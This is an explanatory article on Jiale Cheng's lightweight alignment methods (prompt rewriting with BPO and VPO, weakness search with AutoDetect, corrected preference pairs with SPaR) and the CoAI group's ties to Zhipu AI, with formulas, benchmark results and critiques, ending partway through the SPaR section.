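# Jiale Cheng's Work on Lightweight Alignment and the CoAI Group's Safety Research

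## Jiale Cheng, the CoAI group and the company behind ChatGLM

Jiale Cheng researches natural language processing at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in the Conversational AI (CoAI) group, which Minlie Huang leads. Cheng has also worked at Zhipu AI, the Beijing company behind the ChatGLM and GLM language models. Cheng's main papers since 2023 are about alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend and prefer, mostly by giving answers that help the user, follow instructions and do no harm.

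Cheng's methods try to do this with limited resources, but they are lightweight in different ways. Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) and its counterpart for video generation, VPO, rewrite the user's prompt without training the model that responds to it. AutoDetect looks for a model's weak points, and SPaR trains a model on corrected versions of its own answers. Both still lead to training, and the work they save is mostly human labelling.

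### Career and publications

Cheng joined the CoAI group as an undergraduate. The profile *Jiale Cheng* on Underline, a conference-video site, lists a bachelor's degree expected in 2023, plans for a doctorate, and research interests in natural language processing, dialogue systems and "Responsible AI". Cheng's Tsinghua email address on papers from 2023 and 2025 contains "23", which fits a doctoral student who enrolled in 2023.

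Cheng's latest dated affiliation is from October 2025, when *Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) listed Cheng under both CoAI and Zhipu AI. In June 2026, Cheng's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Jiale Cheng*) still belonged to the organisation page of Z.ai, Zhipu's international name. This suggests a continuing link but does not prove employment, and Cheng's position at the end of 2026 remains unconfirmed.

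Cheng's early papers are about chatbot safety, and are listed on the page *Jiale Cheng* in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics. In 2022 Cheng was one of nine authors of DiaSafety, a dataset of replies that are unsafe because of what came before them. For example, "Sure, go ahead" is unsafe if the user has just asked about driving home drunk. Existing safety filters did badly on such cases. A second paper that year presented a way to generate conversations likely to provoke a given reply, and used it to produce more than 120,000 conversations in 12 categories. InstructSafety (2023) was a safety detector that Cheng and four co-authors trained on 39 human-annotated datasets. Cheng was also first author of PAL, a dialogue model for emotional support that infers what sort of person the user is.

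Without an interview or policy statement, a reader has to infer Cheng's views on AI risk from work of this kind, which deals with toxic replies, bad advice and misunderstood instructions. That work is not enough evidence to attribute to Cheng a position on AI governance or longer-term risks.

Other researchers share Jiale Cheng's name. CSAuthors, a bibliography site, credits a single Jiale Cheng with at least 56 papers between 2020 and 2025, including studies of infant brain surfaces, private information retrieval and predicting college basketball results. Only papers with a CoAI or Zhipu affiliation, or with Cheng's regular co-authors, can safely be attributed to the Tsinghua researcher.

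### Training on human preferences

Suppose a user asks a model how to get red wine out of a white shirt. Answer A is to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and treat it before washing. Answer B is to put the shirt in a hot dryer, which sets the stain.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the model on example prompts with good answers. Someone first has to write an answer like A, and the model then learns to reproduce it token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Judging answers is easier than writing them, so a developer can instead show annotators both answers and record that they prefer A. The two answers and the recorded preference form a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from many of these pairs.

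Huang is a co-author of Zhipu's own account of the procedure, by Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. They first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y_w* and rejected answer *y_l*, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is about 1.31, and training pushes the reward model back towards the annotators' choice.

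The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, Hou and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its SFT starting point. They also subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, since a score that is high for a poem may be ordinary for a maths problem.

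Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler. It writes no fresh answers during training and works on the pair directly. Let *g(y)* be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to an answer *y*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to it. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the new model has become more inclined to give A, relative to the starting model, than to give B. In its original form DPO needs no reward model, although Hou and colleagues kept one to help them select the pairs.

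To check whether this worked, developers run more comparisons, using either people or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. A common summary is the win-rate gap, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. On 400 Chinese instructions, human annotators preferred the PPO version of a 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM 30% of the time and the SFT version 15% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap is 15 points overall, but 32 for creative writing and only 2 for mathematics. Hou and colleagues attribute this difference to people's preferences, which depend more on style and format than on careful reasoning.

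LLM judges are biased toward long answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO, so some of its higher scores from GPT-4 may reflect length. But length can't explain all of the improvement, because PPO made the 6-billion-parameter model's answers slightly shorter and its score still rose from 4.58 to 4.90 out of ten.

### The cost, and who cannot pay it

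Hou and colleagues trained their reward model on 221,866 human comparisons, but it agreed with annotators only 65% of the time on test data. They needed at least 8 to 16 servers, each with eight A100 graphics processors, to run PPO on a model with 32 billion parameters for two to three days. Generating new answers generally takes more than 80% of that time. The training also made the model stop calling itself ChatGLM when users asked who it was, and sometimes produce broken JSON, a data format that other software has to read. To address this, the team mixed some of the human-written SFT examples back into the training.

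Users of a black-box model, one they can reach only through its inputs and outputs, cannot train it with PPO or DPO. Both methods change a model's weights, the numbers inside it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this lack of access as one of their main arguments for rewriting prompts, along with the expense of training and the difficulty of telling what training has changed. The access argument matters more to outside users than to Zhipu, which holds the weights of its own models.

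### Ties to the developers of ChatGLM

ChatGLM comes from Zhipu and the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a separate Tsinghua laboratory from CoAI. Jie Tang connects Zhipu and KEG. Tang's slides *GLM* present the model series under KEG's name, and a 2026 report by the news agency 财联社, *港股人工智能表现居前 智谱盘中涨超40%市值破万亿港元*, calls Tang the founder of Zhipu.

Cheng did the BPO work as an intern at Zhipu around 2023, according to a footnote by Cheng and colleagues, but this does not show that BPO was used in ChatGLM. In *ChatGLM*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) list techniques they developed for the models. The list includes ChatGLM-RLHF and a self-critique method for mathematics, but not BPO. Zhipu may still have used BPO internally, but there is no evidence that it did.

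Zhipu also paid for the project's computing and its API queries to other companies' models, and Chinese state research programmes supported the work too. The paper does not state the amounts, and sponsorship alone is not evidence that Zhipu influenced the results. BPO is cheap to run, but the project that developed it was well resourced.

Xiao Liu, who shares first authorship of the BPO paper with Cheng, belonged to both KEG and Zhipu, and Tang and Yuxiao Dong of KEG are also co-authors. All three appear again with Cheng and Huang in 2025, as co-authors of LogicGame, a test of rule-based reasoning (in the Anthology's listing for *Xiao Liu*), and of a survey of post-training methods (in its listing for *Minlie Huang*). The collaboration therefore outlasted one student placement, though it does not make CoAI a department of Zhipu.

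The 2024 ChatGLM report looks like the closest tie and is the hardest to interpret. Its team list includes Cheng, Huang and Hongning Wang, also of CoAI, along with more than fifty other people, ordered alphabetically by first name with no description of what each person did. Cheng's list of fourteen papers on Hugging Face omits the report, though the co-authors leave little doubt that this is the same person. Huang's part is easier to trace. According to a workshop biography, *Prof. Minlie Huang*, Huang led the development of CharacterGLM, a model for conversations in character. Zeng and colleagues count it in the ChatGLM family.

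Huang and Hongning Wang, but not Cheng, are also authors of ChatGLM-RLHF. The pipeline it describes was used for the public chatbot, so the paper is the strongest evidence that CoAI's senior researchers worked on alignment in a Zhipu product. It also describes the resource-intensive kind of alignment that Cheng was trying to avoid.

### Shared tests and judges

Cheng, Huang, Liu, Dong and Tang worked on AlignBench (2023), a test of alignment in Chinese. It has 683 questions in eight categories, each with a human-checked reference answer, and an LLM judge scores a model's answers from 1 to 10. Hou and colleagues used it to compare SFT, DPO and PPO. Zeng and colleagues used a revised version to compare GLM-4 with its rivals. GLM-4 scored 8.00 overall, level with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of an earlier GPT-4, which scored 7.46.

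That result deserves some caution, because GLM-4's developers overlap with the test's designers and knew what it rewards. But the judge was GPT-4, a competitor's model, and the questions and code are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

For CritiqueLLM, first author Pei Ke, Cheng, Huang and others trained a model to judge answers by writing critiques as well as giving grades. A laboratory with its own judge does not have to pay for a closed model to do every evaluation. When CritiqueLLM graded answers one at a time, the rankings of whole systems based on its grades were about as good as GPT-4's. Its critiques could also help a strong model such as ChatGPT improve its answers.

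### Later work on Zhipu's models

By 2025 Cheng was credited on work at the core of Zhipu's model development, including GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and text. Cheng's individual contribution to that model is again unknown. Cheng's role in Glyph, which the team built on Zhipu's GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, is clearer because Cheng is listed first among its four core contributors.

Glyph reduces the number of tokens needed to read a long document by turning the text into page images, which a vision-language model then reads. It is not an alignment method. Its compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of visual tokens the images use. *Jane Eyre* is about 240,000 text tokens, too many for a model that can take in 128,000. As images it uses about 80,000 visual tokens, a ratio of 3, so it fits.

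Cheng and colleagues first trained Glyph on text in many visual styles. They then used a language model to search for the best font size, resolution and layout through repeated trials and scoring. Finally, they applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which an LLM judge checked the answers. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Glyph averaged 50.6 against 47.5 for the text-only model Qwen3-8B, at a compression ratio of about 3.3.

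Results on Ruler, another long-text benchmark, depended heavily on resolution. At an average compression of 4, Glyph scored 72, while four text-only models of similar size scored between 86 and 89. Glyph beat them only at a higher resolution, which lowered compression to 2.2 and raised its score to 91. Cheng and colleagues left out a Ruler task that involves copying long random identifiers, because it is so difficult for vision-language models. They also note that Glyph generalises less well across tasks than text models do.

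### Zhipu in 2026

Zhipu AI, which paid for Cheng's computing in 2023, has since become one of China's most prominent AI developers. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to the business daily 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱涨幅扩大至13%，总市值重回1万亿港元* (2026). Its market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, after the release of GLM-5.2 (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*.

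Zhipu completed financing of around US$5 billion in September, including about US$2 billion from a share placement, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which can process images and accept a million tokens of input, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Yicai reporter 吕 (2026) wrote in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that management expected to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December.

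## Rewriting the prompt instead of retraining the model

In Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), a smaller model called the prompt optimizer rewrites the user's prompt, and the target model answers the new version.

Cheng and colleagues had to train the optimizer, but they used preferences that other groups had already collected. They needed no new labelling and no separate training run for each target model.

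### From answer pairs to prompt pairs

Each training example started as a prompt with a good answer and a bad one. Cheng and colleagues took these from four public datasets and kept 14,395 after filtering. People had chosen the better answer in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 had chosen it in the fourth, which supplied 5,000 examples.

They gave ChatGPT the prompt and both answers, and told it to compare the answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. ChatGPT then had to rewrite the prompt to make a model more likely to produce something like the good answer, without losing information or adding very detailed demands. For example, if the good answer to a request for an app name explained the choice and the bad one didn't, the new prompt might ask for a brief explanation.

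This gave about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. Cheng and colleagues used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. For a user's prompt *X* and a rewrite made up of the tokens *x₁* to *x_N*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid X, x_{<t})$$

where *x_{<t}* stands for the tokens before *x_t*. If the optimizer gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds about 2.3. The two answers do not appear in the formula, because they have already shaped the rewrite. In use, the optimizer sees only the user's prompt.

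One test prompt is a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. The optimizer's first rewrite is only a request for "the consequences". Cheng and colleagues then fed each rewrite back into the optimizer. The second version mentions the war's duration, its impact and the Holocaust, and the third is a request for a detailed analysis that covers a longer war and more casualties. The fourth is identical to the third, and the fifth adds a muddled clause about preventing the Holocaust.

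They picked this example by hand, but it shows a risk as well as a benefit. The user asked an open question, and by the third version the prompt specifies much of the answer. It even includes "the likelihood of the Holocaust" as a topic, though the Holocaust happened despite the Allies having broken Enigma. On the set of 80 test questions that includes this one, repeated rewriting helped gpt-3.5-turbo for four rounds, and the benefit shrank slightly in the fifth.

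### What the 22% measures

The best-known result is a "22% increase in the win rate" for ChatGPT. The figure is actually a win-rate gap, averaged over four test sets. GPT-4 compared gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to the rewritten prompts with its answers to the originals. On Vicuna Eval it preferred the former 60.0% of the time and the latter 31.3%, a gap of 28.7 points. The gaps in percentage points were:

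| Target model and rewriting method | Vicuna Eval (80 prompts) | Self-Instruct Eval (252) | Dolly Eval (200) | BPO-test Eval (200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, BPO | 28.7 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4, BPO | 6.3 | 2.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, rewriting without feedback | 26.3 | −18.7 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The average weights each test set equally, whatever its size. Weighting each prompt equally instead lowers the gpt-3.5-turbo figure only a little, to 20.2. The average is more misleading for GPT-4, because most of the gain comes from Dolly Eval.

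The last row is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. In this one, gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without learning from good and bad answers. It did almost as well as BPO on Vicuna's open-ended questions but badly on the more specific tasks in Self-Instruct. The preference data seem to have helped mainly by preventing rewrites that made answers worse, since almost any elaboration worked on Vicuna.

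With Claude v1.3 as the second judge, the average gap was 19.3 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, 9.2 for GPT-4 and 6.5 for rewriting without feedback. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with BPO also beat the 70-billion-parameter version without it, by 11.9 points under one judge and 8.7 under the other. But the larger model improved with BPO too, so rewriting did not remove the advantage of size.

These scores show that prompt rewriting helped models from 2023, but not how much it would help models from 2026.

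### Comparison with PPO, DPO and OPRO

Cheng and colleagues also compared BPO with training the target model on preferences. They trained two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, with PPO and DPO, and set the results against the original Vicuna with BPO. The average win-rate gaps were:

| Comparison | 7B, GPT-4 as judge | 13B, GPT-4 as judge | 7B, Claude as judge | 13B, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
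| BPO against PPO | 13.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| BPO against DPO | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| BPO plus DPO against DPO alone | 12.8 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 14.0 |

BPO clearly beat this version of PPO. However, the PPO run lasted one epoch with a training toolkit's recommended setting. The BPO paper calls such algorithms "notoriously unstable", so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The claim that BPO beats DPO is much weaker. With GPT-4 as judge, BPO's average lead depends on the 80 Vicuna questions. If every prompt counts equally, BPO trails DPO by about 2.5 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger. It is fairer to call this a tie, which is still a good result for a method that doesn't retrain the target model. The clear gains from using both methods together suggest that a developer who has already trained a model with DPO could still benefit from rewriting prompts.

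OPRO, another prompt-optimization method, searches for one instruction to use for a whole task. Cheng and colleagues ran it on 200 examples from each category of the Dolly dataset, and it lowered GPT-4's scores in more than half of the categories. In one summarization run, its final prompt asked for "the advantages and disadvantages of this technique", which is useless for most texts. BPO rewrites each prompt separately, which avoids this problem.

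BPO can also produce training data. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset, had an OpenAI model answer them, and trained the original 13-billion-parameter Llama on the results. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on the original Alpaca data by 53.8 points. Training on a random 1,000 of the new examples was enough for a lead of 36.5 points. This use gives up BPO's main advantage, which is that it avoids training the target model.

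### Where the rewriting fails

Anyone can read a rewritten prompt, so BPO's mistakes are easier to find than a change buried in a model's weights. Cheng and colleagues read 500 examples and described some typical errors:

- The optimizer turned a request to discuss "a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence.
- A request for a short essay on the Second World War became a request for a detailed one. Cheng and colleagues traced this to training examples in which annotators had preferred answers that ignored the instructions.
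- A user supplied a passage and asked for five facts from it about dolphins. The new prompt dropped the passage.

When a user asks for a summary of a long text, the optimizer tends to alter the text as well as the instruction, because its training data contained few long prompts.

The evidence on mathematics is mixed. The BPO paper reports an average gain of more than 10 points on closed tasks, which include mathematics, reasoning and coding, but its limitations section says the optimizer seems not to have learned how to improve mathematical prompts. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) offers a possible reason. Across several optimization frameworks, edits that made prompts more complex were correlated with worse results in mathematics and multi-step question answering. This may apply to BPO, which often adds requirements to prompts.

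### Longer answers or better ones?

BPO's results come entirely from LLM judges. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers to reduce position bias, but they did not ask people to compare them. They also did not control for length. They instructed GPT-4 to ignore length but also to value depth and detail, and their instructions to Claude did not mention length. Many of BPO's rewrites include requests for explanations or more detail, so longer answers could account for some of the gains.

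Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PAS* on six newer models, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with both an ordinary and a length-controlled score. BPO raised GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary score by 8.5 points but its length-controlled score by only 0.3. Across all six models, the average gain was 4.0 points on the ordinary score and 2.1 on the length-controlled score, so length explains about half of the improvement on this benchmark. Llama 3 70B kept most of its gain when length was controlled, while Qwen2 72B got slightly worse on both scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the six-model average fell from 49.6 to 49.2 with BPO.

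PAS is a rival method that adds text to the user's prompt without changing the original wording, so its developers had a reason to show BPO's weaknesses. But PAS has the same problem, raising GPT-4 Turbo's score by 19.2 points before length control and only 1.5 after.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a different criticism in *P-Aligner*, that BPO never defines what makes a prompt better. Their optimizer learned from edits based on explicit principles, such as adding background or improving the tone. A reward model scored the answers each edited prompt produced. On BPO's four test sets, GPT-4 Turbo beat reference answers from GPT-4o an average of 7.5% of the time with the original prompts, 22.4% with BPO and 57.6% with P-Aligner. BPO still helped a stronger model than those in its first experiments, but P-Aligner did much better with less than half as many parameters.

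### VPO: feedback from the finished video

Prompt rewriting has a more obvious purpose in video generation, because developers train these models on long, careful descriptions of clips, while users type requests such as "A person is hugging." In *VPO*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter optimizer to rewrite such requests to be more like the training descriptions.

Under the method's three principles, a rewritten prompt should be harmless, match the user's request except where safety requires a change, and be detailed enough to help the model make a good video. In the first stage, GPT-4o expanded about 10,000 real user requests into prompts of around 100 words, then criticised each prompt against the principles and corrected any faults. The optimizer learned from the final versions through supervised fine-tuning.

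The second stage used DPO. For each of about 10,000 more requests, the optimizer wrote four prompts, and Cheng and colleagues built preference pairs in two ways:

1. **Text feedback:** if GPT-4o found a fault in a prompt, it wrote a correction. The correction became the preferred prompt and the faulty version the rejected one.
2. **Video feedback:** prompts that passed the text check went to a video model. VisionReward, a model that scores videos according to human preferences, then rated the results. The prompt that led to the better video became the preferred one.

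The video feedback is an important advance on BPO, whose training never tested whether a rewritten prompt led to a better answer.

The main experiments used CogVideoX, an open video model. On MonetBench, a video-quality benchmark, the 5-billion-parameter version scored 3.77 with users' original requests, 4.03 with GPT-4o's rewrites and 4.15 with VPO. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model given a few examples, therefore achieved about two-thirds of VPO's improvement. On a test of whether videos contained all the requested objects, the three scores were 45.7%, 72.2% and 75.7%.

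Human evaluators also preferred VPO, by 37.5 points over the original requests and by 14 over CogVideoX's official rewriting method. This evidence is valuable because BPO had no human evaluation. An optimizer trained with the smaller CogVideoX also raised the MonetBench score of a different model, Open-Sora 1.2, from 2.90 to 3.18.

Cheng and colleagues then compared VPO with Diffusion DPO, which trains the video model itself on preferences. VPO scored higher, and combining the two scored higher still. But the scores came from VisionReward, which Cheng had helped to develop and which had also supplied VPO's training signal. VPO may have scored higher partly because it had been trained to raise VisionReward's scores. Human evaluators would have made the comparison more convincing.

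### When a safer prompt is a different request

Both optimizers rewrite unsafe prompts to make them safe, sometimes by replacing what the user asked for. In one example, BPO turned a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about preventing car theft. VPO turned a hospital scene with open wounds and blood on the floor into one about caring professionals in a clean room. It also changed a scene of a person falling in front of a subway train so that someone catches them just in time.

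Human annotators rated the safety of videos generated from 200 prompts in T2VSafetyBench, a safety test for video models, on a four-point scale. VPO produced a larger share of completely safe videos than rewriting by GLM-4 or GPT-4o. When the second stage of training optimized only for video quality, without text feedback, the videos were less safe than after the first stage alone, so it evidently can undo some of the earlier safety training.

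In a separate test of the prompts themselves, using 500 user requests, GPT-4o judged 0.4% of VPO's prompts unsafe and 4.8% imprecise, compared with 2.4% and 8.6% of its own rewrites. However, the accuracy principle makes an exception for safety, so a rewrite that removes the central event of a violent scene can still count as accurate. The test does not measure how often VPO sanitises legitimate requests, such as those for a war film or a medical training video.

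When a system silently rewrites a prompt, the user may think the model misunderstood, whereas after a refusal they know that the system won't do what they asked. Because the rewritten prompt is in plain language, developers could reduce this problem by showing it to users for approval. For a clearly dangerous request, openly refusing may still be more honest than answering a different question.

### Do larger models still need it?

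In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that optimizing prompts helps less as models grow. On a movie-review test, optimized prompts improved accuracy by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and 1.1% for the much larger DeepSeek V3.

That trend comes from EvoPrompt, a method that evolves prompts for a particular task. Zhou and colleagues tested BPO only on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, not on the Qwen models, and its effect on scores ranged from −0.8 to +0.6 points. The tasks were classifying reviews and news stories, summarizing conversations and simplifying sentences. BPO was built for varied user requests, which leave more room for clarification than a fixed instruction to classify news stories.

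The study is therefore good evidence that BPO did little for two large models on these tasks, but it does not show that BPO's benefit declines with size. The original BPO experiments with Llama 2 are also inconclusive on this point. With GPT-4 as judge, the gains for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were 17.4, 18.1 and 16.8 points. With Claude as judge, they were 10.5, 11.7 and 6.7 points.

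The clarity of the original prompt may matter as much as the size of the model. Song and colleagues found that BPO and P-Aligner both helped less on Arena-Hard, and suggested this was because its prompts were already clear and specific. BPO also gave almost no improvement when they placed a fixed set of example answers before each prompt.

The claim that one optimizer can serve every model also needs qualification. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that the same rewrite had opposite effects on different language model deployments. A developer would therefore need to retest BPO on each target model, even if the optimizer needs no retraining.

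The best prompt can also depend on how many answers the model samples and how they are combined. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions. Prompt 1 leads to a correct answer 40% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second, while prompt 2 succeeds 62% of the time on both. For a single answer, prompt 1 is better on average, at 65% against 62%. But if the model answers ten times and the most common answer wins, prompt 1 falls to about 63% and prompt 2 rises to about 77%, because voting improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and reduces it on those it usually gets wrong.

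Mahmud and colleagues therefore choose the prompt and the number of samples together. In their experiments, this beat optimizing the two separately by up to 25%, and optimizing only the prompt by up to 50%. They did not test BPO, but Song and colleagues tried it with best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average win rate against GPT-4o rose from 2.0% to 6.4%, so BPO can still help when a model samples several answers, though a different rewrite of the prompt might have helped more.

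The most direct evidence on newer reasoning models comes from *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), which tested four kinds of prompt optimizer on qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gains in accuracy. On gpt-6, one optimizer improved performance on a financial-analysis task, but Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of that gain to scoring rules copied from the judge into the prompt. Most of their comparisons used only 20 test examples, and they did not test BPO. They conclude that a better prompt can fix misunderstood instructions and formatting errors, but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

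## Finding weaknesses and training on corrected answers

A better prompt cannot teach a model something it doesn't know, so developers have to fix some failures by training the model. Cheng's next two methods produce data for this training. AutoDetect searches for questions that a model gets wrong, and the model then learns from good answers to them. SPaR corrects answers that break an instruction, then trains the model to prefer the corrected versions.

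### An exam written for one model

A benchmark tests every model on the same questions, which is useful for ranking models but can miss the faults of a particular one. In *AutoDetect*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a different test for each model, covering instruction following, high-school mathematics and Python programming. The approach resembles red teaming in safety research, applied to ordinary tasks.

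GPT-4 plays three roles. The Examiner divides a task into categories and lists up to six test points in each. The Questioner writes five starting questions for a test point. The target model answers them, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten against a reference answer it wrote. The Questioner then uses the earlier questions and their scores to write a new question that the target model should score lower on. It does this ten times. The Assessor reads the worst answers and proposes a test point missing from the list. If the Examiner accepts it, the search continues with that test point.

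The Assessor added different test points for different models. In the role-play category, it added business and financial scenarios for Llama 2 7B, and historical, poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5.

Cheng and colleagues measure the search by its identification success rate (ISR):

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{\text{number of answers scored below 4}}{\text{number of answers scored}}$$

The judge's instructions limit a wrong answer to a score of 3, so a score below 4 should mean an error. Averaged over the three tasks, the ISR was 69.0% for Llama 2 7B, 36.1% for GPT-3.5 and 26.7% for Zhipu's GLM-4-Air, the lowest among the closed models. Llama 3 70B, an open model, did best overall at 21.5%. The questions get harder on purpose and each model faces different ones, so these are not ordinary error rates. Even so, the order of the models was close to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's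 votes.

Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. Mistral Large had to find the angle opposite the longest side of a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25. It answered 82.82 degrees, but the correct answer is 90 degrees, because 7² + 24² = 25².

Three annotators checked 150 items. They found 98.0% of the questions reasonable, agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 88.7% of the answers, and considered 87.3% of its reference answers correct. They could consult GPT-4's explanation of each verdict, which may have raised the agreement. Some questions were faulty. One published example asks for a function that turns a Python set into a list in its original order, but Python sets don't keep an order.

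### Why more failures can teach less

To test whether the failures were useful, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned each open model on about 1,000 of the questions, using GPT-4's reference answers as targets. If the human check is representative, about one in eight of those answers was wrong, but the models still improved.

The main test of instruction following was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count. The share of prompts on which Llama 2 7B met every requirement rose from 32.3% to 42.5%. Llama 3 70B's share rose only from 76.9% to 79.1%, about 12 more prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama 2 70B gained 13.1 points and Llama 3 70B gained 0.2. Llama 3 70B had less to learn from GPT-4, and it already answered 92.2% of the GSM8K problems correctly.

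Later rounds of testing and training helped less than the first. Llama 2 13B's IFEval score rose from 34.3% to 43.3% after the first round, 45.4% after the second and 47.1% after the third. Its ISR on instruction following fell from 50.2% to 43.4%, so the search still found many failures.

Cheng and colleagues also compared AutoDetect with three other ways of generating questions for Llama 2 7B. Self-Instruct has a model write new instructions without looking at the target's failures. OPRO, the prompt-optimization method that Cheng had earlier compared with BPO, searched here for difficult questions. PAIR is a method for finding jailbreaks, adapted to ordinary tasks. On instruction following, the results were:

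| Source of the questions | ISR (%) | IFEval after training (%) | Repetition in wording (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 20.4 | 35.7 | 0.40 |
| OPRO | 72.9 | 34.8 | 0.41 |
| PAIR | 62.3 | 37.2 | 0.45 |
| AutoDetect | 56.8 | 42.5 | 0.25 |

AutoDetect's 56.8% covers only the search stage. With the starting questions included, it is 43.3%.

OPRO found the most failures but improved the model least. A search that aims only for low scores is rewarded for returning to a weakness it has already found. If a model can't avoid a forbidden letter, a hundred questions about forbidden letters will produce a hundred failures, and training on each one teaches the model much the same thing. AutoDetect uses a list of test points to make the search move on to other possible weaknesses.

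The wording of the questions is only a rough measure of this variety. In coding, OPRO's questions were less repetitive than AutoDetect's (0.38 against 0.46). But the model trained on OPRO's questions solved 14.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 18.7% for AutoDetect. When Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by category, AutoDetect's were spread more evenly, so covering many kinds of task probably matters more than varying the wording.

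Training also works better when the failures come from the model being trained. Llama 2 7B improved more when it trained on its own failures than when it trained on those of GPT-3.5.

### Two different stories make a poor comparison

AutoDetect trains a model on GPT-4's answers without showing it what was wrong with its own. Preference pairs can show the model its mistakes, but *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) argues that the usual way of making these pairs obscures what the model should learn.

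Their example is a request for a story that ends with "The devil is in the details". A model writes two versions. One retells *Little Red Riding Hood* and has the right ending, while the other retells *Hansel and Gretel* and doesn't. The first becomes the preferred answer only because of its ending, but the two stories differ in nearly every sentence.

The DPO loss shows why this matters. It depends on *g(y_w) − g(y_l)*, the difference in how far training has shifted the model towards each answer. For an answer made up of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, *g* is a sum over tokens:

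$$g(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the two stories are identical until the last sentence, every term before that sentence is the same in both sums and cancels out, so only the ending can lower the loss. If the stories differ throughout, nothing cancels, and the model can lower the loss by becoming more likely to write about wolves.

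Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on artificial pairs. In one task, the model had to write a letter a certain number of times. The rejected answer was always in lower case with the wrong count. When the preferred answer was in capitals, the model quickly learned to use capitals but was slower to learn to count. It did better when both answers were in lower case. In a second task, the model had to write a story with given first and last sentences. Training on pairs with different plots left it worse than before.

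The capitals experiment exaggerates the problem, because the irrelevant difference was the same in every pair. Differences between ordinary stories vary from pair to pair and should partly average out. Cheng and colleagues also measured similarity in real pairs and found it only modestly higher for corrected pairs (0.90) than for independent ones (0.85).

### The actor and the refiner

SPaR therefore makes its pairs by correcting answers. Cheng and colleagues had a language model add requirements to about 50,000 ordinary prompts, using an expanded version of AutoDetect's list of constraint types. This left about 43,000 complex prompts.

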